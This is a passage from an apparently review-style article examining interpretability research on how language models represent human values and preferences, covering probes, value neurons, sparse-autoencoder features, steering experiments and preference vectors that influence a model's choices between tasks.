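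Reblitz-Richardson makes a stronger claim about dilemmas: that the model represents the moral tension itself rather than a verdict. He trained probes to distinguish neutral sentences from texts in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. About 12% of each dilemma direction lay in the plane of its two foundation directions, compared with 4% for planes of foundations that the dilemma didn't involve. But the training didn't require the probes to detect a verdict, and he didn't ask the model to resolve the dilemmas, so the probes could have missed a verdict even if the model had formed one.

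The Schwartz vectors have a similar limitation. Han and colleagues obtained a vector for power as well as for benevolence, although models tend to rate power last. A model can therefore have a direction for a value that it rejects. The word "intrinsic" is also too strong, because it means only that the system prompt was empty, and the user's message could still have prompted the value. The large overlap between the intrinsic and prompted vectors suggests that a model uses much the same representation of achievement when it gives ambitious advice unasked as when it follows an instruction to value achievement.

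Ranking the model's values requires a score for each value as well as a direction. *Model vs. User* (2026) uses a linear probe to convert activations into ten scores, one per Schwartz value, at every turn of a conversation. For Qwen3 14B, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the labels in its datasets. But because the probe learned from labelled text, a high score may reflect only the topic of the conversation.

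Comparing scores across different kinds of text is also risky. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for authority and loyalty performed close to chance when he used them to classify the dilemmas, because the threshold between "moral" and "neutral" had shifted. Along the probes' directions, the moral text still scored higher than its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. In the invented bonus example, the formula came from texts about equality but the new text was about dividing money, so the midpoint may have moved, and a score near the original midpoint might not mean that the model has no leaning.

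Better labels, such as utilities fitted to a model's own choices, would bring a probe closer to the model's values. Training a probe on these labels yields a preference vector, but the probe may still pick up information that the network never uses.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself and then report success as if the activations had contained the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations have no reason to contain these random labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word.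 They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the two would have seemed equally informative. But selectivity is an imperfect check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a type of probe that did well on the control task although other evidence suggested that it learned little by itself, and questions whether random labels really keep the activations from helping the probe.

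A simpler precaution is to compare a probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reports a probe on Gemma 2 9B that distinguished an obedient orientation from an emancipative one with 96.7% accuracy. But 90.0% of the 60 items had the same label, so the probe got only four more items right than always guessing that label would have.

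These checks test what the probe contributes, but they can't show whether it is reading the value or a feature that accompanies the value in the texts, such as emotional wording. They also can't show that the rest of the network uses the information. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that probes could accurately read properties a model didn't need for its task. Also in 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts that a property that was easy to decode was not necessarily important for the task.

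A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. So a failed probe doesn't show that a value is irrelevant to a model's choices.

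Han and colleagues' own data contain a milder case, in which the direction that best identifies a value in text isn't the one that most strongly produces it. They trained linear probes to recognise responses that expressed a value, and the probes reached an F1 score of about 0.95. But steering with the probes' weights had a weaker effect on the PVQ than steering with the difference-in-means vectors. In Qwen2.5 7B, the intrinsic probe weights raised scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference-in-means vector.

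### How far steering answers the objection

Steering can show that a direction can affect a model's output, which probe accuracy can't. Adding the power vector made Qwen2.5 7B seek more power in the games, so the vector does more than correlate with text about power. But this doesn't show that the model uses the direction when nobody adds it.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering a model by adding a vector to its activations, including a difference-in-means vector, generally produces activations that no prompt would produce. The model's behaviour under steering may therefore be weak evidence of how it normally works.

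Successful steering also doesn't single out one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding perpendicular components to steering vectors left their effect on behaviour practically unchanged, in tests covering five traits and two model families. If many directions work equally well, a researcher can't identify one as the model's representation of benevolence. This matters especially for geometric arguments, such as those about the circle of values, because they depend on the exact angles between the vectors.

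Failed steering is also ambiguous evidence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between individual positive and negative examples point in similar directions. A vector may therefore fail because its examples were inconsistent, and the model may still represent the value in some other way.

Removing a direction comes closer to the original question because it tests whether the model's ordinary behaviour depends on that direction. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on OLMo-2 7B. Deleting a moral foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations of texts about that foundation more than those of texts about other foundations, and the difference grew in deeper layers. He calls the result preliminary because he didn't compare it with deleting a random direction. The test also measured how the model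 continues moral text, which again concerns what it understands and expresses. To show that a model values equality, the researcher would have to delete the equality direction while the model divides the bonus, and find that this changes its choice while deleting random directions does not.

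## Which neurons and sparse-autoencoder features are tied to human values?

A value vector is spread over thousands of numbers in the residual stream, and several different vectors may steer a model equally well. Neurons and features in a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) are easier to specify, because each has a layer and an index number that other researchers can look up. If a model's values depended on a small set of these neurons or features, researchers could count them, record their activity while the model makes a decision, and switch them off one at a time. Han and colleagues' search was discouraging, since few of the neurons it selected had an identifiable connection to values, but there are other ways to search.

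### How ValueLocate selects neurons

Han and colleagues started with a value vector and looked for neurons whose output pointed along it. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead compared how often each neuron is active when a model plays a person who holds a value and when it plays that person's opposite. They call the method ValueLocate.

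They worked with Schwartz's four higher-order groups, such as conservation, rather than his ten values. For each group, GPT-4o wrote 80 descriptions of people who fit it and 80 of their opposites, for a total of 640. It also wrote 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas. Each prompt combines a description, a question, and an instruction for the model to forget who it is and adopt the perspective, tone and attitude described.

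The researchers add up each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a prompt, and count the neuron as active if the total is above zero. They then calculate

δ = p⁺ − p⁻

where p⁺ is the share of prompts describing the value in which the neuron is active, and p⁻ is the same share for prompts describing the opposite. If a neuron is active in 62% of the prompts for conservation and 55% of the prompts against it, δ is 0.07. ValueLocate keeps a neuron as positive if δ is at least 0.03, and as negative if δ is −0.03 or lower.

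To push the model towards a value, the researchers change each neuron's activation m according to its δ:

- δ ≥ 0.03: m becomes m × (1 + γδ)
- δ ≤ −0.03: m becomes the smaller of m and 0
- otherwise: m stays the same

γ sets the strength and is 2 in the main experiments, so the neuron in the example would become 1.14 times as active. Swapping the treatment of positive and negative neurons pushes the model away from the value. A neuron just above the threshold gets a boost of only 6%, while one just below −0.03 loses all its positive activation, so much of the effect may come from the silenced neurons.

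### What editing the neurons does

Su and colleagues tested four models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on 100 questions per value group. A language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for how strongly it reflected the value. The researchers compared ValueLocate with three existing methods for finding neurons, none of which was designed for values. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

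| Value group | Pushed towards: ValueLocate | Pushed towards: best other method | Pushed away: ValueLocate | Pushed away: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 2.35 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 3.85 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The two edits leave scores 2.3 to 2.9 points apart, a large gap on a five-point scale. The researchers' tables omit the unedited models, so they don't show how far each edit moved a model from its ordinary answers. A separate test gives better evidence on whether the choice of neurons matters. Editing 10 to 50 of the selected neurons raised the scores steadily, while editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference.

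But the best scores from the other methods are also 1.8 to 2.6 points apart. Unless those methods picked mostly the same neurons, many different sets of neurons can shift how a model talks about values, and ValueLocate's set works somewhat better than the rest.

In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons qualified, or at most 57 of the 14,336 in a layer. Most were in the middle layers, around the 15th. The count depends on the threshold, so it doesn't show that values occupy a tiny, identifiable part of the network. Su and colleagues chose a threshold of 3% because it kept the value scores fairly high without making the text much worse. Han and colleagues' criterion selected far more neurons in a model of similar size.

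The role-playing prompts create a more serious problem. Both sides of the comparison contain the same instruction to play a role, so neurons that respond only to that instruction should cancel out, but the other differences between a cautious traditionalist and a rebel, including tone and vocabulary, remain. The sum also includes the words of the description itself, so a neuron can qualify just by responding to text about tradition.

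The test questions don't remove this problem, because their prompt tells the model to imagine being a real person with authentic thoughts and emotions. ValueLocate may therefore find neurons that help a model play a character who holds a value. Han and colleagues' comparison of prompted and intrinsic vectors suggests that these neurons only partly overlap with those involved when nobody assigns the model a character.

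### Steering features and predicting side effects

Changing one value may change others too. A person who comes to care more about achievement, for example, might also come to care more about power. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to map these side effects in two small models from 2024, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, using SAE features instead of neurons.

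Their prompt asks the model to answer a yes-or-no question "according to your values". They took the 25 SAE features that were most active on the words "your values" and multiplied each by 100, one at a time. The questions came from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires, and measured 17 dimensions. An answer scored +1 if it favoured the dimension, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if the model was unsure.

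The researchers also varied the character that the model played, giving it names, jobs and personality types. With 100 characters, one blank character and 25 features, they obtained 2,525 sets of scores. They then applied the Peter-Clark algorithm, which looks for cause and effect in such data. It starts by linking every pair of dimensions, then removes a link if the two scores are unrelated or become unrelated once it holds other dimensions constant. It uses the pattern of remaining links to determine the direction of cause and effect for some of them.

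If the resulting graph is right, changing one dimension should also change those downstream of it but no others. Kang and colleagues checked this with 25 characters and questions that they hadn't used to build the graph. They compared the graph's predictions with those of a reference graph that GPT-4o drew.

| Model and method | Found graph: expected changes that occurred | Found graph: unexpected changes | GPT-4o's graph: expected changes that occurred | GPT-4o's graph: unexpected changes |
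|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, characters | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma 2B, SAE features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, characters | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, SAE features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

A useful graph should have a high number in the first column and a low one in the second. For SAE features, the gap between the two columns is 28 percentage points in Llama 3 8B but only 6 in Gemma 2B. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a change in score of any size or direction.

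The arrows may not represent one value influencing another. The Peter-Clark algorithm assumes that no hidden factor affects two dimensions at once, but the characters and features could easily do so here. Playing a nurse, for example, might raise a model's scores for both empathy and understanding, even if neither raises the other. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention can affect several dimensions directly, and use this to explain the unexpected changes.

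The paper also concludes that the models' value structure differs from human theories such as Schwartz's, but its comparison shows only that GPT-4o guessed badly. The changes that GPT-4o's graph ruled out occurred more often than the ones it predicted. GPT-4o drew this graph from a list of 17 names, with a prompt that mentioned Schwartz's theory and common sense. Only achievement appears under the same name among Schwartz's ten values, and the list includes "anxiety disorder", which isn't a value. Schwartz's theory also describes which values go together and which conflict, not which cause which, and the comparison includes no human answers. The graphs that Gemma and Llama drew for themselves predicted the side effects no better.

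The SAE features had narrower effects than the characters. On average, a feature changed just over four of the 17 dimensions in each model, while a character changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. Each feature also tended to push a given dimension the same way, with about one reversal for every five changed answers. Kang and colleagues see this as a sign of precision, though a weaker intervention would also change fewer dimensions. They did not boost randomly chosen features by the same factor, which would have shown whether the features active on "your values" are special.

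### Features for the moral foundations

The most extensive search for value features so far uses moral foundations theory. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, seven trained only to continue text and the assistant versions of those seven.

For each foundation, they took the difference between the mean activations for just over 200 short vignettes of moral violations and for a similar number of breaches of social convention. This contrast is stricter than Reblitz-Richardson's, which used neutral sentences, because it separates moral wrongs from acts that are merely unconventional. The moral vignettes weren't uniformly more negative in tone than the social ones, so the vectors are unlikely to detect only unpleasantness.

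To compare the vectors with human judgements, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled with a single foundation. They projected each post's activations onto the matching vector at every layer and checked whether labelled posts scored higher than non-moral ones. In all seven text-continuation models, the labelled posts scored higher for all five foundations in at least one layer. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. The models had therefore learned something about these distinctions before assistant training, as Reblitz-Richardson also found in smaller models. Assistant training had mixed effects on this separation, increasing it for care in Llama 3.1 8B but reducing it for every foundation in Qwen2.5 7B.

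But the agreement with human labels is weak. Even at the most favourable layer, a random post labelled "authority" scores higher than a random non-moral post only 61% of the time in the median text-continuation model, where chance would be 50%. For loyalty, the figure is 56%. In the text-continuation version of Llama 3.1 8B, the non-moral posts scored higher in a third of cases across layers and foundations, compared with 4% in the assistant version. These numbers do not fully support Yu and colleagues' description of the models' moral concepts as matching the structure of human judgement.

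The foundations also didn't form the two groups that the theory predicts. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, but fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and purity stood apart in 12. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of the predicted groups either, although the foundations in his models paired up differently.

Yu and colleagues used existing SAEs for four of the models to break the vectors into smaller parts. At every fourth layer, they selected the ten features whose directions were most similar to each foundation's vector. They then found the passages that most activated each feature in a sample of 50,000 web documents, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages shared. GPT-5.1 could assign a foundation to a feature only if the evidence was strong. Three psychologists and two computer science students checked the features it assigned to a foundation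 and corrected about 8% of the interpretations.

Some features are easy to understand. In the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, feature 44965 in layer 23 responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, such as a passage about maggots eating rabbits alive. Others respond to health advice or to definitions of roles in an organisation. The researchers found many features for care and authority, fewer for fairness and purity, and none that they could confidently assign to loyalty.

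They then steered the models while the models answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2). They set the steering strength as a share of the residual stream's usual length, up to 20%. At the best layer, the score rose and fell almost in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. The shifts were often modest. For the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, the reported slope of 1.42 means that steering at the full 20% raises a score by about 0.28 on a five-point scale.

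Adding the ten SAE features together had a larger effect than adding the foundation's vector in 17 of 20 cases. In one model, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, it also lowered the MMLU exam score by up to 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the vector. The researchers chose features that point in roughly the same direction as the vector, so some effect was likely. Because they added all ten at once, the experiment can't show what any single feature does.

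Yu and colleagues also steered models along the direction from authority to care and gave them Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire. They expected scores for universalism and benevolence to rise and scores for tradition and conformity to fall. Across these values and their two higher-order groups, 76% of the changes went the predicted way. None did in the text-continuation version of Mistral 7B, and answers to a question about political ideology moved as predicted in only four of the 14 models. The results are fair evidence that the directions affect more than one questionnaire's wording. However, Yu and colleagues call the outcomes moral behaviour, though all of them are questionnaire ratings. The experiments show that the directions and feature sets can change a model's stated values, but they don't test whether its choices change too.

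### How far to trust a feature's label

Some labels that passed the human check fit only loosely. One feature assigned to fairness responds to passages about the strength of scientific evidence. One assigned to authority responds to mentions of assistants, such as an assistant professor. An example passage for a purity feature is about how the body breaks down a drug. The search will turn up cases like these because it considers the ten features nearest to each foundation in every layer, even when none of them is a close match.

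The loyalty results show that a feature's label does not always predict its effect. GPT-5.1 did not confidently identify a loyalty feature in any of the four models. But in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding the ten features selected for loyalty clearly changed loyalty scores, while adding the loyalty vector had much less effect.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain part of this by separating what activates a feature from what the feature makes the model write. They tested thousands of features in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. A feature has a high input score if the tokens that activate it are on this list, and a high output score if boosting it makes the listed tokens much more likely to come next.

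Very few features have both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary", but boosting it has no useful effect, and boosting it too far makes the model break down and repeat "school". Another, in layer 22, has an input score of zero, yet boosting it makes the model write fluent sentences about hair. Features in early layers mostly detect things in the input, while those in later layers mostly affect the output.

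Selecting features by their output scores makes steering work better. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, the score for SAE steering at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in Arad and colleagues' own runs. At layer 31, it rose only from 0.39 to 0.47. The paper's headline improvement of two to three times seems to come from comparing its results with AxBench's published SAE scores, which were lower than the scores the paper itself measured without selecting features. Prompting the model scored 1.08 at layer 20, about twice the best SAE result.

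This matters for the value studies because Kang and colleagues chose features by what activated them, and Yu and colleagues labelled theirs the same way. Output scores would only partly solve the problem. They work well for a concept like hair, which has a few obvious words, but a model can act fairly without writing "fair", so a feature that promotes the word may not make the model's behavior any fairer.

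The effect of a feature can also change with the strength of the intervention, so a label may describe the feature's behavior over only part of its range. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B whose most activating passages were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At high strength, boosting the feature eliminated the disclaimers. At a moderate strength, it made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Boosting a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, replacing the disclaimers with a collective "we".

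The effect of suppressing one feature can also depend on whether others are still active. Suppressing any one of three features in Qwen3 1.7B left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, while suppressing all three filled them with placeholder text. So if a researcher suppresses one benevolence feature and nothing changes, other features may be compensating. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that standard checks for repetitive text missed badly degraded answers, including some with a vocabulary a third as varied as normal. A shift in value scores could therefore come from a damaged model whose answers still pass those checks.

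Even at a fixed strength, the same feature can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the model's predictions changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features linked to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in copying or following rules, but even the fact features' effects usually varied in several ways. Nobody has run this test on features for human values. Features for a value such as fairness seem unlikely to have more consistent effects than those for facts, because fairness calls for different actions in different situations.

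There is also no single correct list of features to find. Hoang and colleagues used three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the same layer of the same model. Their procedure for selecting the features needed to change a city's country picked 12,900 in one SAE, 2,828 in another and 3,654 in the third. Leask and colleagues, cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, found that the features also change with SAE size. A large SAE may have separate features for physical and emotional suffering where a smaller one has one for both.

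### What a value feature is evidence for

A well-labelled feature is evidence that the network distinguishes a certain kind of text. For example, the passages that activate the feature for graphic suffering clearly belong together. But like a value vector, such a feature doesn't show what the model prefers. Steering with a random-direction control can also show that a feature influences what the model writes, but only at the strengths and in the contexts tested.

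Counting features can't show how many values a model has or how much weight it gives them. Finding more authority features than loyalty features in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, doesn't establish that the model gives more weight to authority. The counts depend on the SAE, the similarity cut-off and how easily the passages suggest a label. Yu and colleagues attribute the missing loyalty features to their limited sample of documents.

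These searches also can't test whether Schwartz's values or the moral foundations are the right categories for a model. ValueLocate and Yu and colleagues began with human categories and kept whatever best matched them. Kang and colleagues chose features without naming a value, but measured their effects only on existing questionnaires. Peng and colleagues consider the main strength of SAEs to be finding concepts that nobody has specified, but none of these studies used them that way. A researcher could instead look for features that predict a model's choices, and only then check whether those features resemble anything on a human questionnaire.

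## Is there an internal representation of preference that drives choice?

The vectors, neurons and features that researchers have tied to human values show what a text is about or what attitude it expresses, but not which option the model prefers. To explain a choice, researchers need a quantity in the network that is higher for the option the model favours, whatever its subject, and that helps cause the choice.

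*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) calls such a quantity an evaluative representation. It represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, while a descriptive representation captures a property of the thing itself. In the bonus example, "this split is equal" is descriptive and "this split is the better option" is evaluative. If a model always prefers equal splits, a probe trained on its choices could succeed just by detecting equality. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of representation only when the model's preferences change while the options stay the same.

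### Probes trained on utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on utilities instead of on texts sorted by value. They recorded a model's activations for each outcome, such as receiving a kayak, and trained a probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's fitted utility. They then used the predicted utilities to predict the model's choice between any two outcomes. At the best layer, these predictions were more accurate for larger models, where their accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices.

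*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews a similar result from Ren and colleagues. They showed models pairs of conversations and asked which one had made the model happier. Probes on 12 open-weight models predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities.

Information about utilities is therefore easy to decode, but it may describe choices without driving them. A probe that detects whether an outcome involves money, deaths or a pet could predict many choices. Larger models represent outcomes in more detail, and they choose more consistently, so their utilities contain less noise. Both differences would make a probe more accurate even if no part of the network represented preference. Williams draws a related distinction between a scale that reflects choices and one that generates them. Fitted utilities show that a model chooses as if it were using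 a scale of value, but showing that the network contains such a scale requires an intervention.

### A vector trained on task choices

Gilg and colleagues had models choose between tasks and then do the one they picked. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, maths problems, harmful requests and prompts that set values against each other. They fitted a utility to each task from the pairwise choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did. They then showed the model each task alone, recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from it. The probe's weights form the preference vector.

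The researchers fitted it on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to tune the fitting, and tested it on the last 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. The predictions correlated with those utilities at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B. When they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data and predicted the utilities of its tasks, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

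To test how much of the probe's success a description of the task could explain, they trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors but doesn't choose tasks. It predicted the utilities less well, especially for unseen topics, but a description still seems to explain much of the success. According to an earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a probe on the version of Gemma trained only to continue text predicted the assistant's utilities with a correlation of 0.63. Since that version has had no assistant training, much of the predictive information must exist before there is an assistant to have preferences.

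Gilg and colleagues require an evaluative representation to have two properties besides prediction. Its score for a task must change when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses.

### Changing the preference but not the task

The researchers shifted the models' preferences with prompts such as "you adore cheese" or its opposite. For tasks about the subjects named in the prompts, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. When a prompt said "you hate cheese" and the task was a maths problem about cheese, the correlation was 0.86. They also gave the models ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence described a subject as fascinating or dull. The task about that subject gained more than any of 49 others in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and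 26 of 28 in Qwen.

These results rule out a probe that reads only the task. But a probe could also produce them by detecting that the task matches something the prompt praised, which is a descriptive fact about the whole text. For a harder test, Gilg and colleagues told the model to play Damien Kross, a character whose tastes reverse the assistant's. He enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics, and followed each request with a response that fulfilled it, as if the model had written it. The table shows the probe's average score for the harmful versions minus its average for the harmless ones, read at the end of the response in Gemma.

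| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector scores harmful conversations higher than harmless ones. The encoder's probe still scored the harmful ones lower, even though the encoder processed the same conversations, including the description of Kross. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the model represents what the evil persona likes as good, using the same direction that was fitted to the assistant's choices.

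The contrast is real but smaller than the change of sign suggests. The encoder's difference also shrank by more than two-thirds, so the text of the conversation explains much of the shift. The encoder even reversed sign on true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie. The clean reversal on harm occurred in only one of the four combinations of model and position that the researchers tested. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in Gemma, the evil persona narrowed the difference without reversing it.

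### Steering the choice

To test whether the preference vector influences choice, the researchers put two tasks in a prompt, added the vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it over the other's. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma, on 150 task pairs in both orders, scaling the vector to up to 6% of the residual stream's average norm. At full strength, the model picked a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector from it and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random direction at the same strength had no effect. The vector worked about equally well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and in other tests it affected whether the model refused requests.

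Steering only one task produced about half the swing. When the model chose between two harmless tasks, subtracting the vector made it avoid a task, but adding the vector made it only slightly more likely to choose one. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks highly, so there is little room to raise their value.

The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, which would matter more if the effect were small. The earlier report found a much weaker effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points, even though it used only pairs on which the model was already undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier report's probe came from layer 31, close to where utilities are easiest to decode, but the later experiments found that steering works mainly in earlier layers, between 17 and 26.

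Steering can also push a network into states that no prompt would produce, so Gilg and colleagues tried a more natural intervention. They ran the same pair of tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations at the end of that prompt, and pasted them into the original run. This flipped the model's choice in 57% of cases. When they pasted activations into only one layer at a time, the effect was strong from about layer 28 to layer 34 and disappeared in later layers.

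In a smaller set of prompts where the copied activations flipped the choice 84% of the time, replacing both tasks with unrelated ones reduced the figure to 31%. So the end of the prompt seems to carry information about both which position to pick and which task the model prefers. This suggests that Gemma evaluates each task while processing its words, gathers the result at the end of the prompt, and uses it to begin its answer. But copying transfers every activation at that position, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference vector carries the result.

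### Transfer to other characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether a vector fitted to the default assistant's choices works for other characters. Besides Kross, Gemma played a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They collected new choices for each character and applied the assistant's vector to activations recorded while Gemma played that character.

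If the probe detected only what the assistant would prefer, its scores should match a character's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. But the probe's scores correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24, while the assistant's utilities correlated with them at −0.15. The researchers repeated this test with probes trained on each of the seven characters, including the assistant. In all 42 pairings of a training character with a different test character, the probe's scores matched the test character's utilities better than the training character's utilities did.

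A correlation of 0.24 is still weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. In the earlier report, the equivalent correlation for a sadist of the same name was −0.16, so even the sign appears to depend on details of the method. The probes also continue to reflect the preferences of the character they were trained on. Across pairs of characters other than the assistant, a probe's scores correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the character it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the character it was supposed to predict.

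Steering carried over better. On average across the six characters, the assistant's vector moved how often the model chose a task from about 5% to 95%. It could make the evil persona pick a harmless task over a harmful one, which is hard to explain if the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

The results for characters trained into a model's weights are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters tested. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.94 with the assistant's utilities and −0.10 with the sadist's, while the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.71 with the sadist's utilities and 0.05 with the assistant's. Training may have given the sadist partly separate preference representations, which matters for whether preferences belong to the model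 or to the character it plays. Larger models may also be better able to keep characters separate. Neither explanation has much support yet, because the evidence comes from one sadist in one model.

### Where the causal evidence runs out

In Qwen, the vector predicts choices, but steering with it hardly changes them. At the layer where Gilg and colleagues could best decode utilities, steering moved the choice by 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. At strengths up to twice the residual stream's average length, the shift ranged from 5 to 17 points and did not rise steadily with strength. Qwen 3.5 122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models. The method may therefore have failed even though the representation exists, and the test used only ten pairs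 of tasks. But so far, the evidence that a preference vector drives choice comes only from Gemma.

Even in Gemma, removing the vector's direction from the residual stream at every token left the model's choice unchanged in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing random directions changed more choices, between 4% and 25%. Gilg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model spreads the computation over many directions and can do without this one. They also consider that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter. That explanation is less convincing because removing a single random direction did change choices.

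Other directions besides the vector also carry information about preferences. The researchers removed the vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated this. Each new probe predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well as the first. On unseen topics, though, accuracy collapsed after the first removal, so most of the later directions seem to reflect which topics the model likes. The second direction reflects more than topic, because it tracked preferences under other personas about as well as the original vector did, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

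Williams calls the steering result the strongest evidence so far that a model places options on a common scale of value that drives its choices, but adds that the vector can be at most part of the mechanism. That seems right for Gemma, since the experiments show that a change along the vector is enough to decide a choice, but also that the model usually makes the same choice without the vector.

### Directions found from other labels

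Other researchers have found directions that affect a model's judgements or choices without training on choices. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, including one that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers.

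The direction also affected tasks unrelated to those statements. Steering along it changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, and which word it picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not from "apple" and "banana". In an alphabetical-order task, steering could make the model answer that "ice" comes before "house" and give the false reason that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues call the direction the valence-assent axis because they think it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees that it is true.

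*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides rare internal evidence from a large commercial model, because the researchers work at Anthropic and could examine Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began by computing a vector for each of 171 emotion words. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, and the researchers averaged the activations over those stories, then subtracted the average across emotions.

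They then had Claude choose between 64 activities, presenting every pair in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The more strongly an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

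To test whether the emotion vectors affect preferences, the researchers added one over the words of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' Elo ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the standard Elo formula, an activity that had won half its comparisons against a given rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the better a vector had predicted the ratings, the more it changed them (correlation 0.85).

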